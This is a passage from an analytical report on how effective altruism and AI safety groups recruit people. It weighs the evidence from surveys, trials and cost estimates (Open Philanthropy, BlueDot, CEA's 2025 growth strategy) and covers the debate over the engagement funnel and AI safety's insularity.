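| Staff time to set up and run | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |

Six months after people applied, Animal Advocacy Careers asked both groups about their attitudes, plans, actions and expected impact. The share who said they had found a new role in which they could help animals was about ten percentage points higher among people offered a call than in the control group. The course's effect on long-term career plans was equivalent to an extra 20% or so of people making small changes. Neither service had much effect on attitudes.

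These differences may not be real. Many people didn't answer the second survey, and more of them were in the control groups. Random selection makes the groups similar at the start, but they may no longer be similar if different kinds of people drop out of each. When Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data by other methods, it found effects of about the same size, none of them statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids the problem of unanswered surveys, and thought the results promising. But it checked only 7 to 13 months after participants applied, and had to judge for itself which jobs were better for animals.

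The organisation guessed that the course was slightly better value. Each place on it took less than a third as much staff time as a call, and extra students would cost almost nothing. But the two services attracted different people, so the trials can't show which would work better for the same person. Applicants for calls tended to know EA already, while course applicants knew less about it. Of the course applicants, 73% were women, at a time when the EA community was about 70% male. The course, which was about animals, seems to have reached people whom a course about EA would have missed.

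### Giving founders a researched idea

Charity Entrepreneurship now calls itself Ambitious Impact (AIM). Its programme responds to two problems described in Giving What We Can's *AIM*: few charities begin with rigorous evidence, and many talented people can't find a job where they would do a lot of good. AIM's researchers first choose promising ideas, and the programme then finds founders, trains them and helps them with funding. For its February 2026 round, Charity Entrepreneurship recommended six ideas, including cutting pollution from brick kilns and finding money for meat substitutes.

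Another idea was to send parents messages when their children's vaccinations are due. Charity Entrepreneurship cites several randomised trials and three Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of many studies, as evidence that reminders can raise vaccination rates by several percentage points. The charity Suvita was already sending them in India. A founder taking up this idea needs to be able to hire staff, raise money and work with health officials, but doesn't need years of studying vaccines. AI safety has no comparable set of tested projects that a capable manager could take on.

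Ambitious Impact (AIM) also ran a programme for founders of ordinary companies, who pledged to give effective charities half of what they made from selling their businesses. *AIM's Founding to Give program* reports that AIM received over 3,000 applications across two rounds and chose 38 founders, about one for every 80 applications. The founders, many of whom had started companies before, launched 24 start-ups. AIM was impressed with them, but in June 2026 it said it would not run another round for now.

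Ambitious Impact says it has launched more than 50 charities. That total includes any that have since closed, so a better measure would be how many still run a programme that works. One of them, Kaya Guides, offers guided self-help for depression in India. By its own figures, 40% of participants in 2024 saw their symptom score fall by at least half, at a cost of about $140 each. Some would have recovered without help, so the charity's effect is smaller than 40%. Kaya Guides can estimate that effect by comparing its participants with similar people who are still waiting for treatment, but no AI safety fellowship can measure reduced risk in that way.

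### The School for Moral Ambition

The School for Moral Ambition, which the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman co-founded, recruits with similar ideas under another name. It urges people to devote their careers to large problems, much as 80,000 Hours does. In its Circles, six to eight people meet regularly to work out what each should do next. These meetings resemble an introductory fellowship, except that discussion starts from the participants' own lives and ambitions.

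By one count, The School for Moral Ambition had more than 25,000 members in over 150 countries. Joining takes only an online account, so membership is more like a newsletter subscription than a Giving What We Can pledge. The school's *Impact report* gives an earlier total of 20,000 members and says that more than 1,400 people, about 7% of that total, had taken part in Circles.

The School for Moral Ambition asks much more of its fellows, who leave their jobs to work on a problem it has chosen. *Meet the Inaugural Cohort of the Moral Ambition Fellowships* lists placements in tobacco control at the World Health Organization and several campaign groups. Other fellows went to organisations working on food and farming. The School deliberately included people who had not been lifelong idealists, while CEA had selected local groups based on how committed their core members were. The School has since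 begun recruiting at Harvard, one of CEA's focus universities, where its *University Fellowship* offers third-year students ten weeks at a non-profit instead of a conventional summer internship.

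## Attempts to measure what recruitment achieves, 2018–2026

Organisers usually know what became of the people they accepted, but they rarely know what those people would have done without the programme. Applicants are often already on their way into the field.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 people apply for a fellowship with 50 places. Half are strong candidates who have a 60% chance of finding a job in AI safety without the fellowship, and the rest have a 20% chance. The organisers pick the strong half, and the fellowship raises their chance to 70%. A year later, 35 of the 50 fellows work in the field. Organisers who count alumni will report 35 careers. Organisers who compare the fellows with the 50 rejected applicants, 10 of whom found such jobs, will report 25. The true effect is five careers, because 30 of the fellows would have found such jobs anyway.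 Both methods exaggerate more as organisers get better at picking people.

Most evaluators have tried to get round this by asking recruits what influenced them.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

The most thorough attempt was the Open Philanthropy survey in which a few elite university groups did so well. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran it in autumn 2020, and Rose describes it in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and other fields suggested whom to invite. As a rough test, they were to suggest someone if they would rather their second-favourite organisation lost a $150,000 donation than have that person barred from the field. Some advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about.

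Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered the survey, and each was paid $200. That is a very good response to a questionnaire that Rose guessed took about three hours. The people nobody thought to invite are a more serious gap than the 25 who didn't answer. Rose says the survey captured mainly success stories and very little about people who started towards this work and then turned away.

Rose and Zabel first asked respondents, in an open question, to compare themselves with siblings or classmates of similar ability and background and to list what had made their own expected impact larger. Respondents then chose the four most important items. Asking people to compare themselves with an imaginary control group is better than asking what they enjoyed, but few can say how their life would have gone if they had missed a particular reading group.

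Later in the survey, the same people rated 34 organisations, authors and meeting places. "Helped me a lot" counted for 10 points, "helped" for 3 and "slightly helped" for 1, with matching negative scores for being hindered. If someone ticked two answers, Rose averaged them, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" came to (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1.

Organisations received 60–70% of the credit given to items on the list, books and other writing 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. On the open question, where people could also name individuals they had talked to, those individuals received about 30% of the credit that Rose could assign to a person or a listed item. Most answers fit neither category. People listed things like a supportive family or a naturally open mind, and only about half of the 867 answers had a clear connection to effective altruism (EA) or related ideas.

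The rankings also changed with the wording. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. Local EA groups led the open answers but came fourth or seventh on the list. When Rose checked 50 people's answers in detail, about a fifth had contradicted themselves. They had chosen a top influence from the list that they had left out of their top four, ahead of one they had included. Rose suspected that people who were prompted with a name sometimes answered an easier question, whether they liked the organisation. Respondents were also giving their answers to a funder that knew who they were.

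Open Philanthropy then weighted the answers by its advisers' guesses at how much good each person would do. This raised OpenAI's score because its staff tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. The weighting makes sense if the advisers can identify valuable careers, but otherwise it builds the funder's opinions into its evidence.

The highest-scoring of the 34 recruitment efforts got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than 10% of the total. Rose had thought that a few might prove more than 100 times as influential as the rest. These scores are weak evidence that recruitment efforts in general are similarly valuable. Open Philanthropy had listed efforts it already thought important, so a project that reached nobody had little chance of appearing. The scoring also narrowed the gaps, since an influence that changed somebody's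 whole career got only ten times as many points as one that helped slightly.

Another problem with the survey's findings on groups is that, according to Rose, a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Running a group may well have deepened their commitment, but someone who starts an EA group is already fairly committed.

Respondents had first heard of these ideas at 20, on average, and thought 16 would have been the best age to hear of them. This is limited evidence for recruiting in schools, because people who liked the ideas at around 20 can't show how an ordinary 16-year-old would react.

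### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people, including staff of AI companies and safety organisations and some promising people early in their careers. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal reports that respondents, without prompting, most often named university groups among their top four influences (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), EA Global and EAGx conferences (12%), and Yudkowsky's writing (11%). At least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding was named by 60%.

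This is decent evidence that organised recruitment mattered to many of these people, since they could have named a partner or their own curiosity instead. But the 60% figure is little help in judging how well the funder chose its grants, because by 2023 it was paying for most of the large programmes.

Bergal herself notes several limitations. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do recruitment and training, whose staff are especially likely to have come through such programmes. Respondents who knew which funder was running the survey may have thought more readily of programmes it funded. Most of the influences also dated from 2020–2022. Only six people (2%) named MATS, which was still new, and a survey today would probably find a much higher share.

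Neither survey reached people who had met a recruiter but did not join. Suppose a campus group persuades five students and annoys ten, two of whom would otherwise have joined later through a friend. A survey would find five recruits who credit the group, although the group's net gain is only three. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to survey people who don't get involved, but thinks one bad impression rarely puts anyone off AI safety. It may be right, but the 2022 critic of campus recruiting described several students who had been put off.

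Surveys that organisations run on their own users can be even more selective. 80,000 Hours advertised one of its user surveys with a banner on its website, but it also invited people who had given feedback, and team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had influenced. This is a sensible way to collect detailed stories, but it can't show what share of users changed their plans.

### What the EA Survey adds

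The EA Survey includes many people no funder would have selected. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 1,850 people took it in 2024. The survey's results differ quite a lot from the funder's.

| Influence | Funder's survey, 2023: among the four main influences | EA Survey, 2024: important for getting involved |
|---|---|---|
| EA groups | 25% (university groups only) | 31% |
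| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 59% |
| GiveWell | not among those reported | 34% |
| LessWrong | 4% | about 20% |

The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. EA Survey respondents could tick as many items as they liked from a list, and they ticked 3.7 on average, so even modest influences were counted. GiveWell is absent from the funder's results because the funder surveyed people working on catastrophic risks, while many EA Survey respondents came to EA through charity. A funder that relied only on the survey of people working on catastrophic risks could easily conclude that GiveWell recruits nobody.

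Personal contact has remained the most common way people first hear of EA. It accounted for 16.3% of respondents in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 22.6% in *EA Survey 2022* and 17.9% in 2024. The share who first heard through 80,000 Hours rose from 12.8% to 13.5% and then 15.8% over the same surveys.

However, 80,000 Hours also helps to advertise the survey. When the researchers excluded everyone it had referred to the 2024 survey, its share of first contacts fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. They can't fully correct for this because EA has no membership list, and a truly random sample has to be drawn from a list of the whole population, as Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains.

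For the 2024 survey, the researchers also read nearly 1,200 descriptions of how people had first heard of EA. They traced 31% to active outreach, such as an advertisement or a talk, and 24% to passive outreach, such as finding an EA website while looking for career advice. The other 45% involved neither. Many of these people had heard from a friend, who may have come through an advertisement years earlier. Counting these indirect effects, outreach could be responsible for more than 55% of recruits, but some of the people it reached directly would have found EA without it.

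Highly engaged members were more than twice as likely as others to say that personal contact had helped them get involved (61% against 27%). People who are already keen go to more events and meet more people there, which would also produce this gap, so the figures don't show that newcomers need more one-to-one conversations.

The EA Survey has also covered what hurt people's involvement in EA. In 2020, according to Rethink Priorities, 13% of respondents chose personal contacts and 10% chose 80,000 Hours. More than half chose none of the listed factors. The true percentages for harm are probably higher, because the survey misses most people who have left.

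### How many careers BlueDot changed

A good example of how these uncertainties affect an estimate is Gertler (2026), in *Building the field of AI safety*, which is the 80,000 Hours guide to field-building. BlueDot Impact's courses had reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now had full-time AI safety jobs. Gertler reasoned that even if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers:

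*careers added = alumni now in the field × share who are there because of the course*

The 10% is an assumption, unlike the 1,000, which is a count. BlueDot added 20 careers if the right figure is 2%, and 300 if it is 30%.

"10% more likely" can also mean two things. If the course multiplied each person's chance of joining by 1.1, about 909 of the 1,000 would have joined anyway and BlueDot added 91. If it raised the chance by ten percentage points for all 7,000 people who took it, BlueDot added 700 and only 300 would have joined anyway. Gertler clearly didn't mean the second, but a reader who remembers only "BlueDot makes people 10% more likely to join" could overestimate BlueDot's effect by a factor of seven.

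The cost of training these alumni is also uncertain. BlueDot Impact has said that it had raised $35 million since 2022 and, elsewhere, that it raised $25 million in 2025. If the $35 million includes the $25 million, it had raised about $10 million by the end of 2024. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact general support* (2024) records a grant of about $5 million over two years, which was part of that earlier money. BlueDot had probably not spent all the new money by the time Gertler wrote, so the training probably cost between $10 million and $35 million.

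| Share who joined because of BlueDot | Careers added | Cost per career at $10 million | Cost per career at $35 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | $500,000 | $1,750,000 |
| 10% | 100 | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| 30% | 300 | $33,000 | $117,000 |

The highest cost is more than 50 times the lowest, and most of that range comes from the assumed effect. Under the 2020 survey's rough test, advisers were supposed to value having each person in the field at more than a $150,000 donation. By that standard, BlueDot is very good value in the bottom row and poor value in the top one. But the test was for people whom experts had singled out, and an average course graduate may be worth much less. The costs also leave out the time of volunteer facilitators and students.

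Adding up several programmes' estimates can count one career twice or miss it entirely. If a student would never have entered the field without a campus group, and would also have given up without a place on MATS, both programmes can truthfully claim to have made the difference, so the total is two careers. If either of two courses would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so neither has any effect by this measure, although removing both would lose the career. A funder deciding whether to keep one programme needs that programme's own effect, but it shouldn't add these figures together to judge everything it pays for.

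### How many recruits stay

A recruit who leaves after two years is worth far less than one who works for forty, so the value of recruitment depends heavily on how many people drop out. *Nerds and cool kids* reports that 84% of respondents to a large Rethink Priorities survey in late 2022 thought they were likely to still be in the movement three years later. If exactly 84% did stay, about 6% would leave each year, twice the rate Todd had guessed for highly engaged members. But surveying current members is a poor way to measure dropout, because it records only their intentions and misses people who have already left. This survey was also taken shortly after a scandal.

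Following a fixed group of people over time is better, but small groups give very imprecise estimates. Suppose an organiser lists 40 people who were active five years ago and finds that eight have left. The five-year drop-out rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 35%, or between 2% and 8% a year. With the 300 arrivals a year that Todd's figures imply, the community would eventually level off at between about 3,700 and 13,700 people, depending on the drop-out rate. An organiser is also more likely to remember friends who stayed than acquaintances who drifted away in their first year, which would make the estimated drop-out rate too low.

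Giving What We Can's donation records avoid both problems, because they cover thousands of people and begin on the day each person joined. They suggest that many people leave early and that most of the rest continue. It is unclear whether careers follow the same pattern, because a donor can stop with little effort, while an AI safety researcher who leaves has to find another job. People can also leave the community and continue the work.

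### What a recruit costs

In 2020 CEA published part of the evaluation it had promised for its local group grants (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2020). It surveyed 145 members of groups that had received ten of its major 2019 grants, and judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of EA. It then graded how much difference the group had probably made to each of the 86. It rated the group's influence as weak in 64 cases, leaving 22 in which it was moderate or strong.

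Ten grants of average size for that year would have cost about $292,000, or $13,000 for each of the 22 cases. Even if the ten grants had accounted for all the money CEA granted in 2019, each case would have cost about $40,000. The real cost could be lower, since other members may have changed their plans too. But CEA was judging the results of its own grants, and a significant action is not necessarily a new career. The grading is still useful because without it CEA could have claimed 86 successes, each at about a quarter of the cost.

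According to the same evaluation, the group at Brown University went from no highly engaged members to 37 within a year of getting a paid organiser, though the organiser decided who counted as highly engaged.

More recently, in a comment on a report by the Centre for Effective Altruism, someone from EA Netherlands described a way to separate the costs of recruiting. The group divides its direct spending on sign-ups by the number of people who finish its introductory course (87), then does the same with its total spending, including general publicity. If it spent €20,000 on sign-ups and €60,000 altogether, each graduate would cost €230 on the narrow measure and €690 on the broad one. If the broad figure stays level or falls as publicity grows, the publicity is probably bringing people in. The method helps with managing a budget, but it doesn't distinguish students who would have joined anyway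 from those who wouldn't have.

Estimating a programme's effect on careers matters more when the programme spends heavily on each participant. MATS spends $27,000 per fellow on stipends and computing alone. If the programme raises a fellow's chance of working in AI safety by 40 percentage points, those items cost $67,500 for each additional researcher. If the increase is only ten points, they cost $270,000. MATS also produces research while it trains people, so only part of this spending should be counted as a recruitment cost.

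The growth of the whole field gives another rough check. If AI safety grew by 40% in 2025, it gained about 310 full-time jobs. Even if Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team had caused all that growth, its $150 million of grants would come to about $480,000 per job. This comparison is unfair because some of the money went to EA generally, some paid for research or replaced people who left, and much of it may produce workers in later years. But a programme that claims to add careers for a few thousand dollars each should be able to explain why growth across the field cost so much more per job.

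Deciding what such a career is worth is no easier. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked 25 people at a meeting of community leaders how valuable different kinds of hire were. A shorter version sent to other organisations got seven replies. Leaders' estimates can help an organisation plan its hiring, but they come from the people who find it hardest to fill their vacancies.

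### Admitting some people by lot

A fairer test would compare people who took part with similar people who didn't. The two trials at Animal Advocacy Careers did this, but they were small and many participants dropped out before the follow-up.

A selective programme could admit its best applicants as usual, reject those who clearly aren't ready and draw lots only among those in between. Reviewers can't reliably tell these borderline applicants apart, so the programme would lose very little by choosing among them at random.

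The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a common rule of thumb is:

*people in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²*

Here *p* is the average share of people who end up in the field, and *d* is the difference between the two groups' shares. Suppose MATS filled 80 of its 120 places as usual and chose the other 40 participants at random from 80 borderline applicants. If 80% of those admitted and 60% of those turned away later worked in AI safety, MATS would need 84 people in each group to detect the difference, which would take just over two rounds. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would require about 300 people in each group, or seven to eight rounds.

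A trial of BlueDot's courses would be much harder. If the 10% assumption is right, the courses raised the share of students entering the field from 12.9% to 14.3%. Detecting that difference would take about 9,200 people in each group, which is more than BlueDot had taught when Gertler made the estimate. BlueDot could still test for a larger effect. If 30% of the alumni who entered the field did so because of the course, about 930 people in each group would be enough.

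Programme staff who don't want to use lotteries can use their existing application scores. Applicants just above the cut-off should be much like those just below it, so a difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme. This comparison costs almost nothing if the programme keeps its old applications. It works less well where mentors make the final choice, as at MATS, because a mentor may turn down a high scorer for reasons the score doesn't reflect.

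Evaluators would also have to wait years for results. Rose found that people typically took two to four years to go from hearing about these ideas to doing the kind of work that got them invited to the survey. Delaying some students' courses by six months would be kinder than rejecting them, but six months is too short to show much about their careers. After several years, it would be easier to look people up on LinkedIn, as Animal Advocacy Careers did, than to survey them.

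Even a good trial would measure only the effect on borderline applicants. That would help a funder decide whether to expand a programme, because the extra places would go to similar applicants. It would be weaker evidence of the effect on the strongest fellows, who may gain more from a good mentor or may have needed no help.

People turned away by lottery may also join another fellowship. The trial would then show what this programme adds when several others exist, which is what its funder needs to know, but not what training as a whole achieves. And it can't show whether the field has grown, since some graduates will take jobs that other candidates would have filled. To find out, evaluators would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead, if anyone.

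## The return to growth and the dispute over it, 2025–2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) deliberately set growth aside in 2024. In 2025 it published a two-year strategy that put growth first, which it described as the first concerted effort to enlarge EA since FTX collapsed. Robinson, its chief executive, argued that people do good when they apply EA's principles to their careers or giving, so having more people do this should do more good. He also argued that growth would show donors, organisers and outsiders that the movement had recovered.

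Robinson also wanted CEA to act as a "steward" of EA. CEA had mostly run events and a forum and supported groups, but now it accepted some responsibility for the movement's reputation and heavy dependence on one funder. Before choosing this course, CEA had interviewed influential people and raised the subject at a meeting of community leaders. Most of the leaders there wanted faster growth, though people who had drifted away from EA were presumably absent.

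CEA said it did not want to grow regardless of the risks, and it worried about scandals, untrustworthy newcomers and a decline in the quality of discussion. Jessica McCurdy, who leads its growth work, had once been more sceptical about growth. She thought a group could defeat its own purpose by trying too hard to grow, and she asked local organisers not to change course because of the new strategy. She advised them to keep advertising widely at the start of term, then concentrate on the people who took the ideas most seriously.

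### What grew in 2025

CEA sorts people into tiers by what they did during the year. Someone who is exploring might read three pages of the main website or click a link in the newsletter. Someone who is actively engaged might finish an introductory course or go to an EAGx conference. People in the next tier are starting to take substantial steps, and CEA identifies them mainly by their attendance at EA Global, which has selective admission. The top tier consists of recent participants in CEA programmes who have since taken jobs that CEA can recognise as high-impact.

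| Tier | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 47,000 | 58,000 | 23% |
| Actively engaged | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| Taking substantial steps | 3,900 | 4,900 | 26% |
| Making significant contributions | about 2,250 | about 2,700 | 20% |

These figures from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) are far above its target of 7.5–10%. The counts are rounded, so a rise from 8,000 to 10,000 could be anything from 12% to 40%. The 20% for the top tier is partly an estimate, because CEA's data supplier had a problem in November and CEA extended the trend from earlier months to the end of the year. The top tier leaves out donors and anyone whose useful job is hard to recognise from outside.

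The tiers can't be added together, since each includes everyone in the tiers above it. The counts for separate programmes overlap too, because one person may read the newsletter, log in to the Forum and attend a conference.

| Programme | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors who viewed at least three pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | 30% |
| Newsletter subscribers who clicked a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | 18% |
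| EA Forum users who logged in | 11,318 | 11,419 | 1% |
| Forum users who read 20 posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |
| EA Summit attendees | 409 | 1,095 | 168% |
| Online course graduates | 561 | 769 | 37% |
| EAGx attendees | 2,866 | 3,238 | 13% |
| EA Global attendees | 2,294 | 2,943 | 28% |
| Highly engaged members of pilot university groups | 36 | 84 | 133% |

Several of the percentages CEA printed don't match its own counts. It gave 20% for EAGx and 233% for the pilot university groups, which its staff mentor closely. For the pilot groups, it seems to have expressed the 2025 number as a percentage of the 2024 number. The percentages for the tier totals do match the counts.

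Most of the growth came from programmes that CEA expanded or improved. It held nine EA Summits instead of three, though average attendance fell from about 136 to 122. Its website redesign may have brought in new readers or only led the same number of visitors to open another page. Better welcome emails raised the newsletter's click rate from 10.6% to 17.5%. CEA's mentors also encouraged groups to send their committed members to EA Global, where attendance largely determines who is counted as taking substantial steps. These changes were sensible, but they would raise CEA's numbers even if no more people than usual were hearing of EA, and the Forum hardly grew.

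Some of the recovery had also begun before the strategy. In autumn 2024, when CEA was not yet trying to grow, all the pilot university groups received more applications for their introductory courses than a year earlier.

CEA achieved this growth with little increase in spending. According to its progress report, its spending rose by 0.4% to $20.5 million, excluding EA Funds and an Oxford office that it took over during the year. Including these, it spent $21.8 million, 7% more than in 2024. Its staff grew from 42 to 66, including 13 people who had transferred from EA Funds and its parent charity's operations team. Savings elsewhere covered the extra salaries.

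CEA concluded that it had probably become much more cost-effective. That follows if the extra participants do about as much good as earlier ones did, but nobody has checked whether they do. Vasco Grilo, a reader, asked whether CEA had considered measuring career changes and extra donations. Rory Fenton, whom CEA had just hired to evaluate its work, replied that this was a top priority but that he was still learning the job.

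Pledges are an exception because they have an estimated dollar value. At CEA's conferences in 2025, 151 people took the 10% Pledge and 205 took a trial pledge. CEA counted each trial as a tenth of a full pledge, for a total equivalent to 171.5 full pledges. At $15,000 per full pledge, that is about $2.6 million in extra donations. If a trial is worth $5,000, as Giving What We Can later estimated, the total is about $3.3 million. Giving What We Can deserves much of the credit, and even the higher figure is only a sixth of what CEA spent. The case for CEA's budget therefore depends mainly on its effect on people's careers.

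For 2026, CEA set a lower target of 10–15% growth in each tier, which would bring the number of people taking substantial steps to between 5,400 and 5,600. CEA wanted to spend the year improving its programmes and designing new ones that could take many more people, then aim for much faster growth from 2027, especially in the higher tiers. One new programme is a four-day bootcamp for people changing careers, which CEA chose to build instead of another eight-week course.

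The plan to improve EA's reputation had gone less well. CEA wanted seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three, partly because EA's reputation made some candidates nervous about taking the job. CEA was also preparing for a Netflix series about FTX.

### Whether the funnel has already answered the question

In May 2026 hbesceli, who had returned to work on CEA's infrastructure grants in 2025 and left in March 2026, published a long criticism of this strategy. People in EA often describe EA as a question, "How can I do the most good?" hbesceli argued that using an engagement funnel means treating that question as settled, because CEA decides in advance which careers and donations count as success, then designs its programmes to lead people to them.

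hbesceli traced this approach to technology start-ups. CEA and 80,000 Hours both went through Y Combinator, a programme for new companies, and both talk about users, metrics and scaling. A start-up can judge itself by revenue. "Doing the most good" is much harder to observe, so organisers use substitutes such as career changes, and a substitute becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for increasing it.

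The best evidence for this comes from hbesceli's own work on the grants to local groups, where renewals depended largely on the new careers members took up. Organisers often gave those same members one-to-one careers advice. Suppose a member is choosing between a job at an AI safety organisation and one at a hospital. The first would look good in the organiser's next application, while the second would need a page of explanation, even if it suited the member better. hbesceli now considers this way of judging groups a mistake, and says students would be right to distrust a university careers adviser who was paid on the same basis.

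hbesceli couldn't say how much the advice had actually changed. An organiser from Lund, in Sweden, replied that the group there pursued a range of goals whatever would have pleased CEA, and thought most other groups did too. Organisers may well resist the incentive, but they would also be the last to notice if they didn't.

McCurdy agreed that EA should remain open to new answers, but said that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone" and that CEA needs some way to tell whether people are acting. She accepted that every measure can be distorted, and asked for evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community.

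Tristan Katz, who is involved in EA in Switzerland, disagreed with hbesceli more strongly. Katz thought EA had always been about finding answers and then using them. Katz said that a science teacher can explain how a cell works and still encourage students to question what they are told, and that organisers in Switzerland do ask newcomers to compare causes for themselves. Another commenter, Euan McLean, asked whether EA's conclusions deserved as much confidence as cell biology. Katz replied that they were perhaps closer to economics or conservation biology.

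The comparison with teaching works better for some of EA's conclusions than for others. Researchers have tested malaria nets in many trials. The claim that preventing human extinction matters more than almost anything else depends partly on whether it is good to create extra happy people, which philosophers have debated for decades. The organiser from Lund cited this as an example of an assumption that EA's introductory material often leaves unstated.

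CEA could test whether its question is open by asking people to rank causes before and after an introductory course, then following those whose final ranking differs from their organiser's. If hbesceli is right, people who accept EA's principles but not its usual conclusions receive fewer invitations and gradually leave, whereas if Katz is right, organisers help them about as much as anyone else.

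Other commenters suggested changing who pays organisers. Kestrel, a Quaker, said that Quakers pay administrators but leave the leadership of their meetings to volunteers. An EA group could do the same with money from its members, and its leaders would then have no salary to protect when they gave advice. Kirsten had proposed member funding in London but could never persuade the organisers, who already had secure salaries from foundations. A group that depends on paying members may also serve their preferences and neglect newcomers.

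Gemma, a volunteer organiser in Britain, preferred different measures of success. She would ask how many people a member felt able to consult about donations or a change of job, and how confidently members could explain their reasoning to friends outside EA. An organiser could do well on both measures without pushing anyone towards a particular employer. McCurdy's objection is that a group of thoughtful friends who never helped anybody else would also do well.

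Richard Y Chappell agreed that growth is good only if EA works well, but pointed out that if it does work well, missing the chance to grow would be extremely bad. So to argue for slower growth, hbesceli needs to show that the funnel's faults are serious enough to outweigh the good that the extra people would do, or that growth makes those faults worse.

### Whether experienced members have drifted away

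hbesceli also thought EA was "dying" as a community. None of the long-standing members hbesceli knew belonged to a local group, and only a few were active on the Forum. Many called themselves "EA-adjacent". hbesceli blamed the funnel for this as well, because it has little to offer people once they have found a suitable job.

Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, who considers herself a long-standing member, saw things differently. She thought EA had gone through a quiet period after FTX and had since recovered. In her view, experienced people spent less time on the Forum and in local groups but still worked on important problems, donated and talked to one another about how to do good. She accepted that there was less open-ended debate than before, partly because AI was progressing so fast that people felt they had to act before they were certain.

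Others gave more ordinary reasons. One commenter said that people who work in EA all day don't want to spend the evening at an EA event and find company among friends and colleagues instead. Another long-standing member said he avoided the Forum because he found it full of bad criticism and bitter people, not because he disliked EA. Katz was happy for groups to serve newcomers, who need them most.

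Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that experienced members use EA's public spaces less. This probably has little effect on the good those members do at work, but it could matter a lot to newcomers, who can't join a private circle of friends and may learn mostly from organisers with only a year or two of experience. Carey, who had earlier given up on the haste consideration, thought people used to find trust and intellectual life in the same community and now had to look for them in different places. He thought some of this was bound to happen as the work became more professional.

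Both sides drew their evidence mainly from people they knew. hbesceli also cited a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% said EA was an ideology, but the poll is weak evidence about current members because it is four years old and was open to anyone who saw it. In the 2024 EA Survey, earlier members were less satisfied than recent ones, which supports hbesceli, but they thought they were about as likely to stay. The survey can't show the effects of the growth strategy because CEA had barely started it.

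CEA could help settle the matter by sorting the Forum's active contributors by the year they opened their accounts. Their number fell by only 11 in 2025, but it would have fallen by the same amount if 300 experienced users had stopped writing and 289 newcomers had started.

### AI safety as a close-knit community

Academics outside the movement had already made a similar criticism of AI safety. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), based on research done at Princeton, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described people in the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: careers advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

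Ahmed and colleagues argued that recruitment and research support each other. They imagined a computer science student who joins a campus society, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career on the advice of people in the same community and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the community's forums. At each step, the people who say which problems matter also offer a way to work on them. This is close to hbesceli's complaint, though Ahmed and colleagues reached it from outside the community.

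Ahmed began the work in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was funding the field. She told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had used Future Fund grants to buy time away from teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the money. She had also met people who wore EA clothing and said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

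The study shows how the parts of the community fit together, but it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth. Most academic specialities also have their own conferences, vocabulary and favourite funders. A description of this kind also can't show whether people came to worry about AI because their friends did, or made those friends because they were already worried. Interviews should be better suited to that question, and Ahmed has since interviewed people who work on alignment. The Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) announced a talk on the first findings.

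The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Its editors told Hendrix that other reviewers had pressed the authors to be less critical of computer science, so the editors designed a more supportive process in which contributors reviewed one another's work. That may have rescued good papers, but it was awkward for a paper criticizing insularity to be reviewed by other contributors to the same issue.

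In the press, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggested that researchers worried about extinction had escaped some of the burdens of academia by building their own institutions, and had perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths could be outside checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that do could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations. Navaie coded all the papers alone and had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, which may be no better.

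In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook papers on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

Some of that contrast comes from the definitions. The model had to put each paper in a single category, and "ethics" covered harms to people and groups, including discrimination, so a paper on racial bias in a chatbot would usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it. The definitions don't explain the growth in safety papers as easily. Going by the percentages, there were about 35 in 2020 and about 1,300 in 2025, and it seems unlikely that one close group of friends wrote them all.

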